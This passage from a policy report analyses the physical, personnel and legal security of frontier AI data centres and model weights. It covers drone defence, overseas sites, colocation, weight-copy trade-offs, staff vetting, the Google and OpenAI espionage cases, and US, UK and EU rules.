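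The main cost is staff. If no command can come in from outside, the company cannot run its sites from a central control room, so each site needs qualified operators day and night. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so two posts need ten. At an illustrative salary of $150,000, they would cost $1.5 million a year. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs that much every seven and a half hours, so cost is a weak objection at a large site. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because ten more people would know the building well, and designs like Comer and Young's try to keep people out of it.

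Those operators also need equipment they can work by hand, such as valves with wheels and generators with a local start button. But nobody can reach a valve in seven seconds, so the automatic response has to be safe too. For example, a pump can be set to run at full speed whenever it loses contact with its controller. That wastes electricity but keeps the accelerators cool while someone finds the fault.

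On-site power frees a laboratory from the grid but usually makes it dependent on fuel. Diesel generators burn about a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would need 600,000 litres a day, or 20 tankers carrying 30,000 litres each. An attacker could stop the site by blocking the road for a few days. Gas turbines need a pipeline instead of tankers, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that turbine supplies are limited.

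A small site is much easier to keep running. If 400 accelerators and their supporting equipment use 800 kilowatts, a 50,000-litre fuel tank lasts more than ten days. A laboratory could therefore stop its training runs and keep a few hundred accelerators working for its security team or for the government. That is a good reason to decide in advance which model has to keep running.

Large transformers reduce the grid's high voltage to one the site can use. They are often made to order and can take two years or more to arrive, so losing one without a spare could close a site for longer than the damage to the servers would. A $5 million spare would pay for itself if it saved the 100,000-accelerator cluster 25 hours of downtime. The spare should stand well away from the transformer it would replace, and the operator needs a crane, a route and a trained crew to move it.

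### Protection from missiles and drones

Guards, fences and cameras at data centres are meant to stop people on the ground. Kahn points out that chillers, generators and gas turbines often stand in the open, where an attacker can disable them without hitting the server hall. The designers of the new UAE sites are considering blast-resistant concrete, more backup power and cooling, interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam drones' signals. They may also put facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

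Housing servers underground in rock protects them very well, weakens stray radio signals and limits the number of entrances. But a large underground hall still has to release all its heat outside. Its cooling towers and power lines can remain exposed, so the operator may need several sets of each, far enough apart that one explosion cannot destroy them all.

Brookings cautions that hardening is expensive and may not be reliable against a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. Suppose a site has 30 interceptors and each stops its target 90 per cent of the time. If 20 drones arrive, about two get through. If 40 arrive, the defenders run out of interceptors and about 13 get through. At $35,000 a drone, the larger attack costs $1.4 million, while the cluster costs $30 billion. Jamming is cheaper per drone but does little against drones that navigate without outside signals.

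There appears to be no public estimate of what such protection would cost for an AI data centre. Spreading the accelerators over more sites reduces what any single strike can destroy, but each site needs its own guards, transformers and air defences. Five 1-gigawatt sites also could not easily replace one 5-gigawatt site for the largest training run, because of the SL5 draft's single-site rule. They would suit a company that serves finished models, if it accepts the extra copies of the weights.

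### Sites abroad

A laboratory can avoid much of this expense by building where missile attacks are unlikely. Before the war, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, recommended that the United States keep developing secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to preserve America's lead in computing power. The Gulf states have plenty of energy and money, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American chips.

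The strikes weakened the case for putting the most valuable models there. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack in the war. A nearby base may provide air defences, but it also attracts missiles, and the AI campus gives an attacker another reason to strike the area.

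Brookings describes three other risks. Spies may find it easier to operate around the site, and the host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how the site works. A company that has spent billions on a foreign campus cannot easily leave, which gives the host influence over it in a later dispute. The first two risks can also apply in a friendly country, because allies have their own intelligence services and laws.

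Brookings wants governments to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, rather than impose a general ban. The distinction is sensible, although the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds data centres abroad, helps fund the project. Training does not need to be near users, so a laboratory can keep it at home. Running a model close to its users gives them faster answers, but the overseas site then holds a complete set of weights. If the model is the laboratory's best, moving only the training home protects the next model but leaves the current one exposed.

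Rules about location therefore work best if they depend on which model weights a site holds. A company could serve an older or smaller model from the Gulf and send the hardest questions to its best model at a domestic site. A round trip by fibre-optic cable to a site 10,000 kilometres away adds roughly a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for an answer that takes a minute to write. But users abroad would lose the best model whenever the cables failed. Kahn notes that 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, where fighting also threatens them.

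### Sharing a building with a rival

Many companies rent space in buildings that also house other companies' servers, an arrangement called colocation. American and Chinese firms share some of these buildings. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that a spy could rent space to get inside, then place a listening device near another company's hardware or alter the hardware itself. They compare this with a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. American officials shut the facility down in 2024 for fear of surveillance.

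The tenants also share electricity, cooling and network connections. A laboratory could put its racks in a locked cage and still depend on a pump that serves the whole floor. A hostile tenant might measure electrical noise on the shared supply, or learn the building's layout and the guards' routines. The SL5 draft's red zones and power conditioning would prevent some of this, but the draft does not resolve the problem of shared cooling.

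It is unclear how often a leading model has been at risk this way. The largest training clusters generally fill buildings of their own, so the danger is greater for copies of a model that a cloud company runs close to customers. Shah and Feldman propose baseline security standards for shared buildings and want American companies to know who their neighbours are abroad. Checking the name on a lease may not be enough, since an intelligence service can rent through a harmless-looking company. For a model valuable enough to draw a state's sustained attention, renting the whole building is simpler than investigating every tenant.

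### Every extra copy is another one to steal

A single strike can destroy a model that is stored at only one site. Storing copies at five sites reduces that risk but gives a thief five places to steal the model from. The table assumes that each site has a 2 per cent chance per year of having its copy stolen and a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a war, and that all of these events are independent.

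| How the laboratory keeps the weights | Chance that somebody steals them | Chance of losing them completely |
|---|---|---|
| One usable copy | 2% | 10% |
| Two usable copies | 4% | 1% |
| Three usable copies | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Five usable copies | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Three encrypted copies, with the key split among the sites | 0.1% | 2.8% |

A second copy provides most of the protection against loss. By the fifth, the laboratory accepts a considerably higher risk of theft to prevent a loss that was already very unlikely. Five copies in one small country could also all be destroyed in the same war, so two copies a continent apart may be safer.

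The last row uses secret sharing. The laboratory encrypts the weights and splits the key into three parts, kept at separate sites, so that any two can rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. A thief has to steal parts from two sites, while the owner can lose a site and still recover the model. With these figures, the method protects against both theft and loss better than a single usable copy does, and a laboratory could adopt it now. The three sites need different administrators, because one person with access to all three parts could rebuild the key.

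An encrypted backup is not enough to keep a service running after a strike, though. Another site needs enough accelerators to take over, and it has to decrypt the weights before it can start. The laboratory could wait to release the key until the main site fails. This would interrupt the service for minutes or hours, but only one usable copy of the weights would exist in normal times. Keeping the spare accelerators idle would be extremely expensive, and renting them out would give strangers a chance to tamper with their firmware before the weights arrive. It would be better for the laboratory's own staff to use them for less sensitive work.

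Emergencies also make it harder to keep people away from the weights. The Gulf firefighters had to enter damaged buildings and turn off the power. In a Weight Enclave, they would pass racks normally restricted to vetted staff, and an intruder disguised as a firefighter might follow them in. Guards cannot delay firefighters for a background check, but the laboratory can vet a local crew in advance. It can also have the racks erase their keys when the alarm sounds, which makes the stored weights unreadable. A false alarm would then stop the service too, so the laboratory must keep copies of the keys elsewhere.

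## What companies cannot do without a government

A laboratory can vet its engineers, or a local fire crew, only as far as the law lets a private employer investigate them. It cannot check applicants against intelligence files or punish a foreign government that sends a spy. A state can do both. People who agree about the threat still disagree about how much the state should do and who should pay for it.

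### Five grades of trust

Thiergart and colleagues want a laboratory to give every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and to review the levels each year. The level depends on the job's access to the weights and to critical security systems, so a technician could need stricter vetting than a vice-president.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
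| SenL-3 | The same form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for people who look after the weights, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form follows the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US government security clearances. The laboratory repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also repeats them when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring reveals something worrying.

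The draft's two-person rule covers operations on the weights as well as access to rooms. Two people must approve any such operation, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. A laboratory can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone. In the catalogue of controls that the draft builds on, NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

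Rotating custodians makes it more likely that two spies will at some point share a shift. Suppose two of a laboratory's 50 custodians secretly work for the same foreign government. If pairs are fixed, there is only a 2 per cent chance that these two are partners, but if they are, they can act whenever they like. If a computer picks a new pair at random for each of three daily shifts, the two have about a 59 per cent chance of sharing at least one shift in a year, though they cannot choose which. Rotation is most useful against a lone spy trying to win over a colleague, because that takes time.

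A team drawn from security, personnel, legal and building staff would watch for signs of trouble and suspend a person's access if it found any. Most of its alarms would be false. If it monitored 500 people on 250 working days a year and wrongly flagged one person-day in a thousand, it would have 125 false alarms to investigate each year. NIST notes that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes. But a researcher who objects to how the company handles safety may show the same signs, so the team needs rules that stop managers from using the team against critics.

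### Why private vetting may not be enough

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but doubt it is strong enough against the attacker they have in mind. A company may use only sources lawfully open to it, while government investigators can compare an applicant's answers with police files, border records and intelligence reports. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, whereas lying on a company's version mainly risks losing the job.

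As an invented example, suppose two of 1,000 applicants are foreign agents, and a company's checks flag 30 per cent of agents and 5 per cent of everyone else. The company would wrongly suspect about 50 people and have a 49 per cent chance of missing both agents. If access to government intelligence files raised the detection rate to 70 per cent, the chance of missing both would fall to 9 per cent. The files would help much less with someone whom a foreign service recruits after the check.

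The March draft lists three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers. A later working draft from the SL5 Task Force narrows the choice to two. Government investigators could vet the most trusted staff, which would give the strongest assurance but might require a new law. Otherwise, companies would rely on the five sensitivity levels.

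### The Google and OpenAI cases

Two recent prosecutions involve engineers at leading AI companies. In each case, officials have suggested a link to a foreign government, but a judge has found the evidence for that link insufficient.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing about three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages of confidential information, some of it about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. In 2023 he founded a company in China. According to Business Today (2026), prosecutors said the company's documents described plans to copy Google's computing platform and improve it for China's needs, and Ding applied to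 a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand but threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

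Each of those carries up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervision afterwards, and ordered him to repay almost $190,000. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the additional fine at $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

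The OpenAI case is at a much earlier stage. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Existing cameras had filmed one of its engineers, a Saudi national, near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded him checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that he had used an office tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

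Prosecutors charged the Saudi engineer with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. The complaint does not allege spying, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. They left open whether he wanted to help himself, a foreign government or both, and said that more serious charges might follow.

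The former OpenAI engineer spent about six weeks in custody before a judge granted him bail of $1 million on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. The court was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The outcome does not appear to be public.

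Two prosecutions are too few to show how common spies are in AI laboratories, and they include only people who were caught. They are more useful for testing the draft's rules. A check when Google hired Ding would not have revealed thefts that began three years later. Limits on second jobs and monitoring of bulk copying had a better chance of exposing him. The draft's rule on foreign contacts could also help in a case like OpenAI's. A real spy would not report such contacts, but a company that discovered them could suspend the person's access for breaking the rule, without proving espionage.

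### Clearances and a workforce from everywhere

American security clearances normally go only to citizens, while AI laboratories recruit around the world. Suppose 40 per cent of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers are foreign nationals. If the laboratory required clearances for every researcher, it would lose up to 400 people, and some would take what they knew to rivals abroad. If it required clearances only for 50 custodians, it would have to find other work for about 20 foreign nationals.

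The smaller programme is clearly more practical, but it fits badly with the SL5 draft, whose red zones can include researchers' own desks.

Citizenship and clearance are also imperfect tests of loyalty. Edward Snowden had a security clearance when he copied NSA files. Peter Williams, a former executive of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). Government vetting makes an insider attack harder to arrange, but a laboratory would still need the two-person rule and limits on what each employee can copy.

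American employment law limits how companies can screen staff on their own. They generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens, unless a government contract requires citizenship. A laboratory therefore has a practical reason to seek a classified contract. Federal law also bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors, though this may matter little because the tests are unreliable.

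Many of the leading laboratories are in California, which does not enforce most non-compete agreements. The SL5 draft's restrictions on employees who leave would therefore have to take another form there, such as a duty to keep secrets. In Europe, data-protection law requires employers to show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate. They can show this more easily for the few people who handle the model weights than for everyone who works in the same building.

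A clearance system would also give the government a veto over who may work on a company's most important models. Officials may base a refusal on secret information that the applicant cannot see or correct. A future administration could use the same power to exclude critics. Independent appeals would reduce this danger, but they would slow a process that can already take many months.

### What else only a state can supply

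Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how, and what they will target next. Companies collect a lot of it themselves, and Anthropic saw more of the intruders who used Claude than most governments could have. But a company sees only its own systems and those of its customers. An intelligence agency may know from intercepted messages that a foreign state has chosen a particular engineer or supplier as a target. It can share the details only if someone at the laboratory has a security clearance.

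For the links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require commercial encryptors that meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. At that level, a device must erase its secret keys if someone opens its cover. The NSA certifies stronger devices for classified networks and controls who may have them. The NSA could let laboratories use these devices, but each site would then need staff the government trusted to handle the keys.

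Governments can also help with chip manufacture. The Trusted Foundry programme could do little for accelerators, most of which come from TSMC, but it is better suited to simple devices that do not need the most advanced production methods, such as the circuit that enforces a bandwidth cap.

American law forbids private companies from jamming a drone's radio signals or retaliating by breaking into an attacker's computers. A laboratory can strengthen its roof and disconnect its network, but it has to leave most active defence to the authorities. If a site needs protection from missiles, its owner has to persuade a government to assign scarce interceptors to it.

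The US government can also impose sanctions, which cut foreign people and companies off from American money and trade. In February 2026 the State Department used a law on trade secret theft for the first time, to sanction the Russian national Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). In October it sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Ding, and Beijing strongly objected (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

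In Ding's case the government imposed sanctions two months after the court threw out the espionage convictions, so it can punish foreign companies without proving in a criminal trial that their state was involved. The sanctions also came about four years after the thefts began. A penalty that slow would do little to protect a laboratory whose lead lasts nine months, although it might discourage future thefts.

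### American rules

Few existing rules apply directly to a laboratory training a frontier model in its own building. The table shows who must comply with the main American, British and European measures.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US infrastructure order, January 2025 | Revoked in July 2025 | Companies building on federal land | Security plans as a condition of the lease |
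| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Government policy | Federal agencies | New standards for high-security AI data centres |
| US defence act for 2026 | Law since December 2025 | The Pentagon and its AI suppliers | A security framework written into contracts |
| US rules on foreign suppliers and investors | In force | Federal contractors, investors, and holders of certain data or chips | Avoiding listed equipment, and screening investors, vendors and customers |
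| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Six companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and reviews by the board |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Introduced in November 2025 | Larger data centres | Managing risks and reporting incidents |
| EU NIS2 Directive | In force, through national laws | Medium and large providers of data centre services | Managing risks and reporting incidents |
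| EU AI Act | Security duty applies since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |

In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to offer federal land for large AI data centres. Companies would have paid for construction and operation, and they had to explain how they would control staff access and protect their supply chains. The order did not specify how capable an attacker the sites had to withstand, so its effect would have depended on the leases. Its strength was that companies had to accept the security conditions to get the land.

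The order had tied the offer of federal land to security plans. President Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with one about faster permits. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, so federal land was still on offer.

The AI Action Plan, published on the same day, sets a much higher goal. It calls for data centres for military and intelligence work that can resist attacks by the most capable states, and for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST to write the standards. But the plan does not bind private laboratories, so the commercial clusters that train the models could stay as exposed as before.

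The defence act for 2026 comes closer to closing that gap. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering the model weights and the methods used to develop them as well as the finished software. The framework must address insiders, tampering and theft, and the Pentagon must include it in suppliers' contracts. This could stop some state attacks if the Pentagon asks for strong measures and inspects them, but a laboratory that disliked the terms could still give up the contract.

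A 2018 US law bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and from contracting with businesses that rely on it. WilmerHale lists several other rules that data centre developers need to consider. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign stakes in a project, including minority stakes, and some foreign purchases of land near military bases. A Justice Department programme restricts access to certain sensitive data by vendors, employees and investors from countries of concern. Because of export controls, operators should also find out who their tenants are and how they intend to use advanced chips.

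These rules make it harder for a hostile state to openly buy access to a site. They do much less against stolen passwords, a recruited employee or a hidden flaw in approved equipment. SolarWinds was an American company, so its customers would have passed any test based on a supplier's country of origin.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Officials from the administration's AI task force later met the six companies to discuss how to carry it out (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for their controls and reviews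 by their boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An auditor who tested access rules and read the logs could find weaknesses that RAND's reviewers, working from outside Anthropic, could not. But the Accord is mainly about model safety, and companies could meet its deadlines without protecting any building against a foreign state. Whether the Accord improves security depends largely on the January standards and on what the auditors may inspect. Amazon and Microsoft, which run many of the data centres that laboratories use, are not among the six companies.

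### Britain and the European Union

The British government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, putting them in the same category as power and water. The label gives operators more government help in an emergency and closer contact with the security agencies, but does not by itself impose new duties.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, adds duties for data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own business. Operators have to manage their security risks, give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

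The bill's electricity test can miss the most sensitive site. A secure building with 400 accelerators would use about 800 kilowatts, below both thresholds, even if it held a country's most capable model. The bill's more important provision may be the one letting ministers give regulated companies specific instructions for reasons of national security. A minister who learned of a planned attack could order a site to disconnect a supplier, which ordinary rules on managing risk would not achieve.

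The EU's NIS2 Directive sets similar reporting deadlines and requires measures on staff, suppliers and continuity. Fines for the most important companies can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive regulates data centres where laboratories rent space from a provider, but it does not treat a company's in-house data centre as a data centre service. A laboratory that builds its own training site may therefore not be covered on that ground.

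The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring adequate protection for models sold in Europe, even when the developer is American and the data centre is outside Europe. A voluntary code written to help companies comply asks them to state which attackers they intend to stop. The list must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the company expects. "Adequate" protection could therefore mean very different things at two laboratories. A model kept only for internal research may fall outside the duty altogether.

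None of the British or European rules sets a requirement comparable to SL5. The rules would probably make routine break-ins harder and get incidents reported sooner. But an operator that met its legal duties might still have no shielding, no vetted custodians and no limit on outgoing data to protect it from a state prepared to spend years on one laboratory.

### Who should decide and who should pay

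Voluntary standards can take effect faster than laws, but they do not solve the incentive problem that Nevo describes. The Accord's first deadline falls three months after the signing, while EU members had almost two years to turn NIS2 into national law and most were still late. Supporters of voluntary standards say that companies understand their own systems and can change them faster than a legislature can amend a law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

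A mandate reduces that problem by making every competitor bear the cost. It also binds companies that would never volunteer. But officials would have to define good security, and nobody yet knows what that is at the top level. A law requiring SL5 today would refer to a draft with open questions about vetting, encryptors and accelerators. It would be much more realistic to require something close to SL3 and add higher levels once somebody had built and tested them. Companies might also move sites abroad to avoid the cost unless the duty applied to the model rather than the site, as in the AI Act.

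Subsidies make sense where security benefits the whole country more than the company. In the earlier illustration of Nevo's argument, protection costs $2 billion and prevents an expected $4 billion of harm, of which the laboratory would bear only $1 billion. A grant of slightly more than $1 billion would make the investment worthwhile for the laboratory, and everyone else would avoid $3 billion of expected harm. A mandate would provide the same protection without public money but leave the laboratory $1 billion worse off. However, officials deciding on a grant do not know these figures, and every laboratory has a reason to claim that it would have spent nothing without help.

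Making a laboratory liable for the harm from a theft could have a similar effect without a detailed rule or a grant. A laboratory that expected to pay the full $4 billion would choose to spend the $2 billion. But it might never discover the theft, and victims would struggle to prove that a particular stolen model had caused their losses. A start-up facing a $40 billion claim would go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would help pay such claims, if insurers were willing to cover an attack by a state.

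Government-owned sites of the kind Nevo proposes are the most direct way to combine clearances, certified encryptors, armed guards and classified warnings. Taxpayers would pay much of the cost, although the government could recover some of it by charging companies rent. The state would also gain great influence over the most capable models.

The choice between legal requirements and public funding can differ from site to site. A basic legal minimum for security suits any data centre that holds valuable model weights, and the owner should pay to meet it as an ordinary cost of business. Public money is easier to justify for the few measures that a company could not or would not buy for itself, such as certified encryptors or a spare secure site for a model that turns out to be critical.

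Government contracts are the quickest way to start on the higher levels, because they can require clearances, inspections and approved equipment without a new law. They will work only if the payment covers the cost of the security, since a laboratory will not spend $2 billion on a protected site to win a $500 million contract. An agency that wants such a site therefore has to fund it openly or share it with other buyers.
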